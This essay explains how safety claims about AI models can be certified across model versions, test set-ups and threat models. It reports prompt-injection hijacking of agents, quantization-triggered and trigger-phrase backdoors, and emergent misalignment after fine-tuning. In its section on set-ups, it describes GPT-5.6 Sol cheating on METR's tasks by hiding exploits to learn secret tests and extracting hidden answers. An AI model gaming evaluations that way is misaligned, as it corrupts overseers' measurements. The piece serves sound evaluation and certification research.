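# Certifying AI safety claims across a disputed set of model versions, evaluation set-ups and threat models

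## What a safety claim says, and which variants it covers

A safety claim is a statement that an AI system will rarely or never cause a certain harm when certain people use it in a certain way. Developers make such claims when they release a model, and regulators, customers and outside auditors then have to decide whether to rely on them. Some of these parties also certify a claim, which means they state in their own name that the evidence supports it.

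Much of the difficulty in certification comes from the ambiguity of "the system". A company may sell several versions of one model, testers can run each version in several ways, and experts disagree about who might misuse it and how. A claim can easily be true for one combination of version, test set-up and threat model but false for another, so readers learn little from a certificate unless it lists the combinations it covers.

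### The safety case and its parts

Safety claims are usually made in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the idea in 1965, and it later spread to carmaking, healthcare and high-rise building safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes the standard definition, which requires the case to show that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment". A safety case therefore has to specify both the application and the environment.

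AI developers adopted safety cases late. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes them as an "aspirational north star" and asks for structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour. Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reported that the company had introduced safety cases and that it reviews models and safeguards at three stages: sandboxed research, use by its own employees, and release to outsiders.

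That staging partly answers Feakins and colleagues, who object that most safety cases for frontier AI justify a finished model at deployment. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and the absence of crashes in test flights is only one part of the argument. Their objection also matters for coverage. A model in a research sandbox and the same model on a customer's laptop have different operating environments, and OpenAI relies on different protections in each, so a safety case for one doesn't cover the other.

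In a safety case, the threat model describes who or what could cause harm with the system, what that harm would be, and how it would happen. For example, a stranger might hide an instruction in a web page. An AI assistant that reads the page while doing a task for its user could then follow the instruction and email the user's files to the stranger. Security researchers call this prompt injection or agent hijacking.

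The evaluation set-up consists of the choices a tester makes about how to test a model: the prompts, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts, whether safeguards are on, and the scoring rule. Sending one question and checking for a refusal is a different set-up from continuing the conversation for twenty turns. According to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in November 2026 that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how a model behaves in real use.

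These choices can change a result substantially. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports tests on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace for testing whether attackers can hijack AI agents. The agent ran on the Claude 3.5 Sonnet model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The strongest stock attack succeeded in 11% of cases. CAISI staff and British colleagues then wrote attacks for this model, trying them out on some tasks and measuring them on others, and the best succeeded in 81%. In a separate test of five attacker goals, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt at each attack to 80% with 25.

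The jump from 11% to 81% comes from changing the threat model, from an attacker who uses whatever is already available to one who studies the target. The jump from 57% to 80% comes from changing the set-up. These categories overlap, since an attacker who can retry without penalty is also a different kind of attacker. It hardly matters to a certifier whether such a choice is listed under threat models or set-ups, as long as it is listed.

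A variant is one complete combination of model version, evaluation set-up and threat model, and a safety claim is either true or false in each variant. For example, the claim "fewer than 20% of hijacking attacks succeed" is true in the variant where the October 2024 Sonnet faces stock attacks, but false in the variant where it faces attacks written for that model.

Some variants need a fourth component, a reward specification, which formally states which behaviour counts as good or harmful. CAISI's five attacker goals ranged from sending a stranger an innocuous email to stealing the user's files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. An average over all five gives the email the same weight as the ransom, so a certifier who counts only serious harm would report a different number.

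### One set of outcomes, two rankings

Even when testers agree on the model, the attack and the task, the recorded outcomes may support more than one claim. The AgentDojo benchmark is a clear example.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an agent tools and tasks in four environments: an office workspace, a Slack account, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill or booking a hotel, and 27 injection tasks, which are the attacker's goals. Pairing every user task with every injection task from the same environment gives 629 security cases, 240 of them in the workspace. After each run, ordinary code inspects the environment and records whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker achieved their goal. The designers avoided an AI judge because an instruction good enough to hijack the agent might also hijack the judge.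 Researchers still use the benchmark. *StepGuard* (2026), for example, places a guard model in front of the agent's tool calls and measures both attack success and the agent's usefulness.

Each run produces two yes-or-no results. The headline figure, the targeted attack success rate, is the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal is met. Calculating it requires deciding which runs to count and how to average them. *What Does an Evaluation License?* (Qin and Tong, 2026) computes the rate in five ways from the public results of three models, all since replaced by their makers, without changing any outcome.

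| Reading | What it counts | Status | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | All 629 standard cases | Admitted | 1.1% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| All runs | Every available run | Admitted | 1.1% | 14.1% | 27.2% |
| Environment average | Mean of the four environments' rates | Disputed | 1.5% | 26.7% | 30.7% |
| Task completed | Only runs in which the agent also did the user's task | Disputed | 1.3% | 32.0% | 19.7% |
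| Worst environment | The highest of the four environments' rates | Disputed | 3.8% | 66.7% | 57.1% |

On the published reading, Gemini is safer than GPT-4o-mini, with an attack success rate of 20.8% against 27.2%. Counting only the runs in which the agent finished the user's task, GPT-4o-mini is safer, at 19.7% against 32.0%. Both readings come from the same set of runs. These rates imply that GPT-4o-mini fell for attacks mostly in runs where it also failed the user's task, while Gemini was hijacked more often in runs where it completed the task. Claude is safest on all five readings.

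An argument for the task-completed reading is that it may capture the hijacks that go unnoticed, since a user whose hotel booking has gone through has no reason to look further. A serious objection is that the attack itself affects whether the agent finishes the user's task. This reading therefore compares the models on different cases, and it excludes the worst runs of an agent that fails the user's task under attack.

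In the body of their paper, Qin and Tong describe both readings as documented, but their appendix lists the task-completed reading as their own proposal and classes it as disputed. The ranking is the same on both of the readings in their main analysis. The reversal is real, but it depends on including the task-completed reading, which has a weaker case for inclusion, and parties to a certificate argue about just this kind of choice.

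### The identified set

Qin and Tong turn this into a small formal object, with machinery that econometricians developed for cases where the data do not pin down a single answer. It has four ingredients:

- $D$, the frozen evidence: the recorded outputs and whatever else is necessary to score them.
- $F$, a family of admitted readings. Each reading $f$ is a complete rule for turning the evidence into a value, $V(f; D)$.
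- $q$, the question, such as "what is the exact rate?", "which model is best?" or "what is the full ranking?"
- $I_q(D, F) = \{\, q(V(f; D)) : f \in F \,\}$, the identified set, which collects every answer that the question receives as $f$ runs through the family.

A question is settled when its identified set has one member. Otherwise, two readings that give different answers are enough to prove it unsettled. For AgentDojo, the identified set for "which model is best?" is {Claude}, whether we use the two admitted readings or all five. The question "what is the full ranking?" has one answer across the two admitted readings but two answers across all five.

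Reviewers decide what goes into the family $F$ by labelling each candidate reading as admitted, disputed or excluded. The analyst then reports results twice, once for the admitted readings alone and once with the disputed ones added. Everything after the labelling is calculation, which cannot show that $F$ is complete.

The identified set has two properties that matter for everything about certification. One is that adding readings can only enlarge it:

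$$F \subseteq F' \;\Rightarrow\; I_q(D, F) \subseteq I_q(D, F').$$

This is because a new reading can add an answer but cannot remove an earlier one. Qin and Tong give an example from BEIR, a benchmark for document search. Five standard measures agree on which of three search systems is best, but in a wider family of 25 measures, each system is best on at least one. A developer who wants a settled claim therefore has a reason to keep the list of readings short, and a critic has a reason to make it longer.

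The other property is that settling a fine question also settles any coarser question whose answer follows from it, as the winner follows from the full ranking. In symbols, $q_2 = h \circ q_1$, where $q_1$ is the fine question, $q_2$ is the coarse one, and $h$ maps each fine answer to a single coarse answer. Settling the coarse question may not settle the fine one, because $h$ can map several fine answers to the same coarse answer. This is how the AgentDojo ranking can vary while the winner stays the same. Someone who cannot certify an exact failure rate may therefore still be able to certify that the rate is below a threshold.

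But asking a coarser question doesn't always work. Qin and Tong also drew ten benchmarks at random, and only three had enough evidence to analyse. In all three, the choice among the admitted readings was enough to change the winner. One was TheAgentCompany, a test of office work, where Claude Haiku 4.5 beats Claude Sonnet 4 on average progress per task (36% against 22%) but loses on tasks fully completed (12% against 15%). With 34 tasks, the second comparison is four completions against five. One more completed task for Haiku would have made it a tie, so this reversal is weak evidence. Chance variation of this kind is a separate source of doubt that the identified set leaves out, since the set records only disagreement between readings.

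The definition for readings also applies to variants, except that each variant has its own evidence. Two readings of AgentDojo share evidence, but two model versions have to be tested separately. The identified set is the collection of answers that a question receives across all admitted variants. Both properties still hold, since neither proof relies on shared evidence. However, we can no longer be certain that a difference in answers comes from a difference in meaning, because two versions that score 0.9% and 1.1% may differ by chance.

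### What is left of the evidence

All of this depends on the evidence still existing. Qin and Tong took a frozen snapshot of Inspect Evals, a large community collection of tests for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, and tried to replay a historical claim for each eligible benchmark. Rules fixed beforehand excluded five of the 129 candidates, including AgentDojo, which they had already audited. They found enough public evidence to analyze only 14 of the remaining 124.

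A breakdown by the first thing missing covers 103 of the 110 failures. In 47, nobody could reliably tie the source files or recorded observations together. Another 35 had no stored outputs for a common set of systems, and nine had no record of what an AI judge had decided. The other twelve had assorted problems, such as metrics that measured different things.

A case from the random draw, a set of 78 hacking challenges, shows how this happens. The public record includes overall scores for two models and a note that a third, a Gemini model, stopped after 42 challenges. Without results for each challenge, there is no fair way to compare the Gemini model with the other two. Scoring its unfinished challenges as failures would count failures that nobody observed, and leaving them out would score it on a different test from the others.

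A certifier who signs off on a figure published last year is vouching for the evidence behind that figure. Rerunning the test would not help with that claim, because a new run produces new evidence and answers a different question. The new question may well be more useful if the model is still on sale.

The count of 110 out of 124 supports only limited conclusions. A missing record doesn't make a benchmark bad, and Qin and Tong say that their count describes one snapshot of one collection. They also searched only public material, and a developer's own auditor may have access to logs that outsiders never see. Public records still matter in practice. Qin and Tong could compute the AgentDojo reversal only because both facts about each run were public. If the record had held only the three published percentages, no one could have worked out the task-completed reading, and the ranking would have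 looked firmer than it was.

### Why "robust" needs a list

Some safety claims don't list the variants they cover. For example, a developer may say only that a model is robust, or that its safeguards hold up under attack. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, gives a formal argument that such a statement is incomplete.

He defines robustness as follows. Let $\mu$ be a distribution over tasks, which says how often each task comes up, and let $\mathcal{D}$ be a family of perturbations, meaning ways of altering a task (a rephrased request, a noisy input). Let $\Pi(\tau)$ be the system's performance on task $\tau$. The system is robust if, for every perturbation $\Delta$ in the family,

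$$P_{\tau \sim \mu}\big(\Pi(\Delta(\tau)) \ge \Pi(\tau) - \varepsilon\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

This means that, for every perturbation in the family, performance drops by more than $\varepsilon$ on at most a share $\delta$ of tasks. Majumdar's theorem is that the guarantee fails if even one perturbation in the family causes such a drop on any set of tasks with positive probability. His corollary is that a robustness claim is "semantically incomplete" if it omits either the distribution or the family.

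The theorem as printed is too strong. If the tolerance $\delta$ is 5% and the worst perturbation degrades 2% of tasks, the guarantee still holds. The proof works only when $\delta$ is zero or the share of degraded tasks is larger than $\delta$.

The conclusion about unrestricted families can still be defended. Suppose a system does well on most tasks and very badly on at least one. If every alteration counts as a perturbation, then replacing every task with that one counts too. Performance then drops on nearly every task by far more than any reasonable $\delta$. So no imperfect system is robust against everything, and a developer who sincerely calls a model robust must have some narrower family in mind, but the reader can't tell which.

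Majumdar concludes that alignment and safety guarantees, too, have to name the tasks, perturbations and resources for which they hold. For a certifier, naming the perturbations amounts to naming the variant set, the full list of variants the claim is supposed to cover.

His definition also allows failure on some share of tasks under each perturbation, but that limit must hold for every perturbation. A claim can be strict about tasks and lenient about perturbations, or the reverse, though people tend to conflate the two.

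### An invented example with 60 variants

The following case is invented. The company, the model and all the numbers are made up, and they stand for no real product.

A company claims that its model, with safeguards in place, completes a named dangerous task in under 1% of attempts. The claim covers four versions: the standard release, a smaller and cheaper release, an updated release, and a version that customers have fine-tuned (trained further on their own data). There are three evaluation set-ups. The weakest gives the model a plain prompt and no tools, the middle one gives it tools, and the strongest gives it tools, prompts refined by specialists, and many more steps.

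The company and its critics have proposed five threat models between them: a novice working alone, an expert working alone, an organised group, a customer's employee who abuses the customer's access, and an outsider who plants instructions in material the model reads. Four versions, three set-ups and five threat models make $4 \times 3 \times 5 = 60$ variants.

Testing shows that the claim is true in 57 variants and false in three. It fails for the customer-fine-tuned version in the strongest set-up when the threat model is the lone expert, the organised group or the customer's employee. In the same set-up, that version stays under 1% against the novice and the planted instructions.

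Across all 60 variants, the identified set for the question "is the rate under 1%?" is {yes, no}, so the question is open. If the fine-tuned version is excluded, the question is settled for the remaining 45 variants. A weaker claim, such as a rate under 5%, might be settled for all 60, depending on how far the three failing variants exceed 1%. The certifier's rule on exceptions determines whether the company can get its certificate for the original claim, with the three failures treated as negligible.

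The 1% in the claim is a share of attempts within one variant. The three failures out of 60 are 5% of the listed variants, which doesn't measure how often people will use the model in those conditions. If most customers fine-tune the model, the failing variants could account for much of its real use. The percentage also depends on which variants are counted. The same three failures are 20% of the 15 variants that involve the fine-tuned version, and 60% of the five in which that version faces the strongest set-up.

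## Listing the model versions and evaluation set-ups

The example gave the invented company four versions and three set-ups. A real certifier has to work out both numbers, and companies make this harder by giving different models the same name.

### One product name, several models

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. The attack on this range has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

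In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer checkpoint, a later saved copy of the same model. The newer checkpoint finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. With ten attempts each, chance alone could explain the gap between the checkpoints, but the newer one also finished a second range in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier one had never completed.

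Two checkpoints were called Claude Mythos Preview, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, traces a public disagreement to the shared name. Some people argued that Mythos Preview was hardly better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They had read scores from an early internal checkpoint, which was close to GPT-5.5, while the participants in Anthropic's restricted release received the stronger April version. A certificate for "Claude Mythos Preview" would have risked the same confusion. A certificate should instead identify the exact weights (the numbers a model learns in training), for instance by a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any weight changes.

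Compression also produces new weights. The usual method, quantization, rounds each weight to fewer bits so that the model takes up less memory and costs less to run. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong et al., 2024) compared three models before and after compression on eight aspects of trustworthiness. Models with 4 bits per weight largely kept their original scores, but scores fell considerably at 3 bits. So a certifier can't treat all compressed copies of a model as a single version.

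An untrustworthy supplier can also exploit the rounding. Egashira and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, trained models to behave normally at full precision and badly after a user converted them to GGUF, a popular compressed format for running models on personal computers. They report a gap of 88.7 percentage points in how often the two copies wrote insecure code. They deliberately trained the models to behave this way, so the result doesn't show how ordinary compression affects an honest developer's model. But a certifier who doesn't trust the supplier has to test the copy that people will run.

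The evidence on fine-tuning is more worrying, because customers do it after the developer has finished testing. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave hostile or dangerous answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never did. The effect disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The researchers also trained a model that misbehaved only when a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

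Few customers train a model on sabotaged code, so 20% is a poor guess for a typical business. But *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi et al., 2023) found that harmless, widely used training data also weakened refusals in GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, though less than harmful data did.

This creates a problem for the invented company's list, which has one entry for "the customer-fine-tuned version" even though each customer makes a different model. A result from one friendly customer's model is very weak evidence about the others. The company could certify one tested fine-tune and exclude the rest, or it could restrict what customers may train on and test the worst cases that the restrictions allow.

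Finally, two versions can share the same weights and differ only in their safeguards. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) sends models harmful requests in four languages and gives 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 1.00, but only because the providers' moderation filters blocked every prompt before it reached the model. These scores measure the filters and can't be used to infer how either model would respond to a customer who reached it without them.

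### What evidence carries over to a new version

Testing every version from scratch is expensive, so developers and evaluators look for ways to reuse old results. One way is to show that the old result left a margin of safety. METR, a research non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, made this argument about OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had already concluded that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create danger through automated AI research or "rogue replication", in which a model copies itself and operates outside human control. It then judged the new model to be an incremental improvement, with no risk-critical changes to its access, architecture or training incentives.

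METR also estimated that the new model could complete tasks of about 2 hours 42 minutes half the time, which was in line with the existing trend. The older conclusion therefore still held, because it had allowed for a more capable model. It carried over only for those two threats, so a safety claim about biological weapons would need a separate argument.

The other way is to show that the new version is no more dangerous than an old one. The European Union made this a formal procedure in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, voluntary rules published in July 2025 that providers can follow to comply with its AI Act. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter matters only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. The chapter is online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

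A provider first needs a "safe reference model", and it has to make the case separately for each kind of risk. A model can serve as the reference if it meets three conditions:

1. The provider put it on the market before the chapter was out, or completed a full risk assessment, found the risk acceptable and sent its report to the EU's AI Office.
2. The provider knows enough about the model's architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
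3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is unacceptable.

The new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three more:

1. The provider foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about.
2. On light-weight benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities, the new model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error. The provider may disregard minor gains that don't materially raise the risk.
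3. No known difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards could foreseeably raise the risk by a material amount, and there are no other reasonable grounds to think it has risen.

The provider must leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement error and missing information. In return, it doesn't have to bring in outside evaluators for that risk. If the new model qualifies on every identified risk, the provider can also skip the six-monthly report that the Code otherwise requires for its most capable models.

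This procedure works best for harms that are limited by what a model can do. A less capable model is usually less help to a would-be bomb-maker, for example. But a compressed copy can be less capable and also refuse less often, and it would still meet the benchmark condition. The last condition is meant to exclude such a copy, but it covers only known differences, and a provider who never tested the copy's refusals doesn't know of any.

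The evidence that the reference model is safe may also be weak. A model that was on the market before July 2025 can serve as the reference without a full assessment if there is no reason to think its risk is unacceptable. This may have been a sensible concession to companies already selling models, but it doesn't show that those models are safe, so a certifier should ask for evidence that the reference model is.

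Small differences can also add up. If each new version may score one point above the last, the tenth may score nine points above the first. The Code seems to prevent this, because a model can become a reference only after a full assessment, and models assessed through the shortcut skip parts of it. Certifiers should follow the same rule and compare each new version with the last fully assessed one, even when a more similar version exists.

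### Changes that should end a certificate

Under the Code, a provider's report must describe the versions on the market, including how their risks and safeguards differ. It must also state the foreseeable conditions under which the provider's justification would no longer hold. Certificates would benefit from stating such expiry conditions too, because they are much easier to agree on before anyone has a product to defend.

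The Code's grounds for revising a report include further training, new tools, more computing power at the time of use, new kinds of integration, serious incidents or near misses, and developments that cast doubt on the original tests. A provider that deliberately changes a model must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. The table lists suggested rules for a certificate based on these grounds.

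| Change | What the old tests still support | What the certifier should do |
|---|---|---|
| New weights, through further training, fine-tuning or compression | Claims about the old weights | Exclude the new version until its own tests, or a valid comparison, support the claim |
| Weaker or missing safeguards | Results from tests with safeguards off | End any claim that relied on the safeguards |
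| New tools, longer runs or more computing power | Claims within the old limits | End the claim for use beyond those limits |
| Serious incident or near miss, with this model or a similar one | The test records, though perhaps not the conclusion | Suspend the certificate and investigate |
| A stronger attack or test method | The narrower claim about the old method | Retest with the new one |

Developers could fairly object that these rules would end certificates constantly, since companies update their products all the time. A certificate can avoid much of this problem by naming harmless changes in advance, such as a new billing page or a faster server running the same weights behind the same filters. Other updates would still end the certificate, and it's hard to see how to avoid that after the Mythos Preview results. A certifier who had tested only the early checkpoint but certified its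 successor too would have been wrong about what the successor could do.

The table is stricter than the Code when a reference model loses its safe status. The Code gives the provider six months to find another reference or complete the assessments it had skipped. During that time, the newer model stays on sale because it is similar to a model that no longer counts as safe. A regulator may accept that to avoid withdrawing products abruptly, but a certifier who has signed in their own name should suspend the certificate at once.

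### How much the set-up can change the result

Even with the weights fixed, testers can get very different numbers. METR's standard measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model kept cheating. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its interim submissions to learn about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

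METR (2026) normally counts cheating as failure, which gives Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. If cheating counts as success, the estimate is over 270 hours. If METR excludes attempts that involved cheating, it loses all its data on several of the most informative long tasks, and the estimate becomes 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

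Which number to use depends on the claim. If the question is whether Sol could carry out a long research project, METR's usual rule makes sense, because real research has no answer key to steal and a stolen answer is no evidence that the model can do the work. But a certifier checking whether Sol stays within its instructions needs to know about the cheating itself, which the usual rule hides in a lower capability score.

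METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that Sol wouldn't enable fully automated AI research, based on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR could answer this broad question without an exact figure, but it used evidence from outside the test. METR also suspects that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often a model cheats, so the set-up may change the model's behaviour as well as its score.

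ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model has to learn without instructions. The harness, the software that connects the model to the test, determines what the model can remember from one move to the next. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize in September 2026, reports scores for both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

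| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best score is 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other. Reasoning effort changes the score by 45 points with the Standard harness but by only three with the Provider Adapter, so it makes little sense to report the effect of effort without naming the harness. With the Standard harness, Astra scored higher with no reasoning than with a little, so a tester who assumes that the strongest-looking setting always scores highest may miss the maximum.

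OpenAI had already complained about the Standard harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same two features, preserved reasoning and condensed conversations, in tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. When Astra came out, many reports compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own coverage did the same. Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, so the comparison didn't separate the effect of a better model from that of a better set-up.

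### Safety results in other languages

Safety scores depend on the set-up, including the language of the prompts, just as capability scores on ARC-AGI-3 do. Gemini 2.5 Flash is safer than GPT-4o on the English prompts of *AIR-BENCH Live*, scoring 0.65 against 0.56, but GPT-4o is safer across English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese together, scoring 0.57 against 0.53. The benchmark uses the same number of prompts in each language, so Gemini must have averaged only about 0.49 in the other three.

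Government institutes from several countries found a milder pattern when they tested two older open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*). Human reviewers checked whether each response was acceptable. Results in other languages were mostly a little worse than in English, but within about 10 to 15% of it. Protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, was much weaker, with only about half of responses acceptable in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili for at least one of the models. On privacy, English did worse than other languages. So a certifier can't test only in English and assume that it's the best or worst case.

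In the same exercise, an AI judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of Japanese responses, often because a response opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. If the judge is worse at Japanese than at English, its errors may explain part of any difference in scores between the languages. The certifier needs some human scoring in every language on the list to distinguish those errors from real differences in the model's behaviour.

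This also affects how to read a more dramatic result from *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026), which put 500 prompts to ten models in each of twelve South Asian languages. GPT-4o labelled every response as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. All twelve translations of a prompt received the same label only 12.8% of the time.

Agreement among twelve labels is a demanding test. If a model behaved identically in all twelve languages and the judge mislabelled a random 10% of responses, all twelve labels would be correct for only $0.9^{12}$, or about 28%, of prompts. Some of the disagreement may also be harmless, as when a model refuses in one language and gives a safe answer in another. The models probably do behave inconsistently, since Pattnayak and Chowdhuri also found large differences between languages in the share of safe responses, but the 12.8% figure exaggerates how often a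 change of language leads to harm.

### Multiverse analysis and specification curves

Psychologists ran into a similar problem with their own data. A researcher has to decide whom to exclude, how to group people and which measure to use, and a different but equally reasonable set of decisions may give a different result. Steegen, Tuerlinckx, Gelman and Vanpaemel (2016), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, proposed running all of them:

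1. List the choices that could affect the result.
2. For each choice, list the reasonable options.
3. Form every combination of options and drop the ones that contradict themselves.
4. Run the analysis on each combination.
5. Publish the whole collection of results.

Their example was a study of whether women's religious and political views change over the menstrual cycle. Researchers can reasonably disagree about which days count as fertile, who counts as single and whose answers are too unreliable to keep. In the new analysis, several of the original effects appeared under only some combinations of these choices.

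The ARC-AGI-3 table is already a small multiverse, with 12 combinations of two harnesses and six levels of effort. Larger multiverses are hard to read, and *Specification Curve Analysis* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2020) presents a way to display and test them. A specification is one complete combination of choices. The analyst first assembles the specifications that are justified, statistically valid and not redundant, then plots their results from lowest to highest, with a panel underneath that marks which options produced each one.

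For Astra, the curve would rise from 17.5% to 62.7%, jump to 96.7% and end at 99.9%. The panel would show that all the results below the jump came from the Standard harness and all those above it from the Provider Adapter. The median of the 12 scores is 79.7%, but no run came within 15 points of that, so reporting only the median would misrepresent Astra's results.

The last step tests whether the curve as a whole could be due to chance. The analyst shuffles the data to remove any real effect, runs every specification again, and repeats this many times. The analyst then compares the real curve with the shuffled ones, for instance by the median or the number of statistically significant results. Simonsohn and colleagues did this for a disputed claim that hurricanes with female names kill more people. They ran 1,728 specifications and found that the real curve was not unusual compared with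 the shuffled ones.

A certifier could use the same test to see whether an update changed a model's behaviour. They would run both versions in every set-up, shuffle the labels "old" and "new" among the runs within each set-up, and check whether the real difference is unusually large compared with the shuffled ones. But this only shows whether there is a difference somewhere on the list. Certifiers usually certify that the harm stays below a limit in each variant, and one variant can be far above the limit even when the overall curve looks reassuring.

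### Which set-ups belong on the same list

Both methods require someone to decide which options are reasonable. In *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) argue that researchers often include options too freely. They sort choices into equivalent, non-equivalent and uncertain.

Options are equivalent if they measure the same thing about equally well, as two neutral wordings of the same request probably do. All equivalent options belong on the list, and if the result changes from one to another, it isn't robust.

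Options are not equivalent if there is good reason to think that one is more valid than another, or that they are suited to answering different questions. ARC Prize says that its two harnesses are for answering different questions. The Standard harness compares models under identical conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures what a model does with the features its maker designed for it. Similarly, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens (small pieces of text) on each of its shorter hacking tasks. The limit keeps results comparable over time, but AISI acknowledges that it understates what models can do. Results obtained under the limit would therefore be poor evidence that a model cannot perform a certain attack.

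In uncertain cases, where nobody knows enough to say whether the options are equivalent, the analyst should run separate analyses to find out how much the answer depends on the choice. If the answers differ, that is a reason to investigate the options, but it doesn't yet show that the result is fragile.

Del Giudice and Gangestad warn that padding a list with poor options can hide a real effect. As an invented example, suppose fine-tuning raises a model's rate of dangerous behaviour from 0.5% to 2.5% when it has tools and leaves the rate at zero when it doesn't. Testing only with tools shows an increase of two percentage points. Adding nine set-ups without tools that differ only in their wording reduces the average increase to 0.2 points and the fine-tuned model's average rate to 0.25%, well below a limit of 1%.

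A developer can improve an average by padding the list of set-ups, but can't remove a "no" from the identified set this way. The answer to "is the rate under 1%?" is still "no" in the set-up with tools, however many others the developer adds. However, a critic can unsettle a claim by adding a single invalid set-up, such as one with a faulty scoring rule, because it can add a "no" that has nothing to do with the model. The certifier therefore has to judge which options belong on the list under either method.

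Suppose the invented company's product comes with tools. The plain prompt without tools, one of the three set-ups, is then non-equivalent for all five threat models, because it tests a weaker product than the one on sale. It may still be useful as a quick first check, since a failure there would be bad news. But passes shouldn't count in the company's favour, and removing this set-up leaves 40 of the 60 variants.

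The choice between the middle set-up and the strongest one depends on the attacker. The Code tells evaluators to match the set-up to both the model's expected use and the skill of the people who might misuse it. An expert or an organised group can refine prompts and run the model for many steps, so only the strongest set-up tests the claim against them. The choice is uncertain for the novice, the customer's employee and the outsider who plants instructions. A novice can't write specialist prompts but may be able to copy them from a website. The outsider doesn't control how many steps the model takes, but a customer may already allow a great many.

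If the certifier keeps both set-ups for the uncertain cases, 32 variants remain, including the three failures. Two of these failures, for the expert and the organised group, come from the only set-up that fits those attackers, so the company can't dismiss them as the product of an extreme test. The third counts only if a customer's employee could get specialist prompts and that many steps, which the company can check by looking at what access its customers give their staff.

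## Listing the threat models

The invented company lists five threat models, all involving intentional harm. It's hard to check whether those five are enough. A company can look up which model versions it has released and which set-ups its testers used, but nobody keeps a register of all the ways a model might cause harm.

### How developers draw up the list

Developers mostly identify threat models by asking experts. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) looked at the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, which set out what would make a model dangerous and what precautions the company would take. He found references to workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting, but no systematic method for finding hazards.

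Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how Google developed its threat models. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Google used published literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own staff's judgement to find scenarios in which the model could help an attacker. For hacking, it studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years, split each into seven phases, and asked one or two specialists per attack what each phase cost. It then estimated how much of the work AI could take over. Google judged the threats from automated AI research too abstract and novel to model with numbers.

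Expert knowledge is useful for listing threat models, but a list based on it can miss threats that nobody has seen yet. Past cyberattacks, for example, are a good guide to how AI could make similar attacks cheaper, but not to attacks that only AI makes possible.

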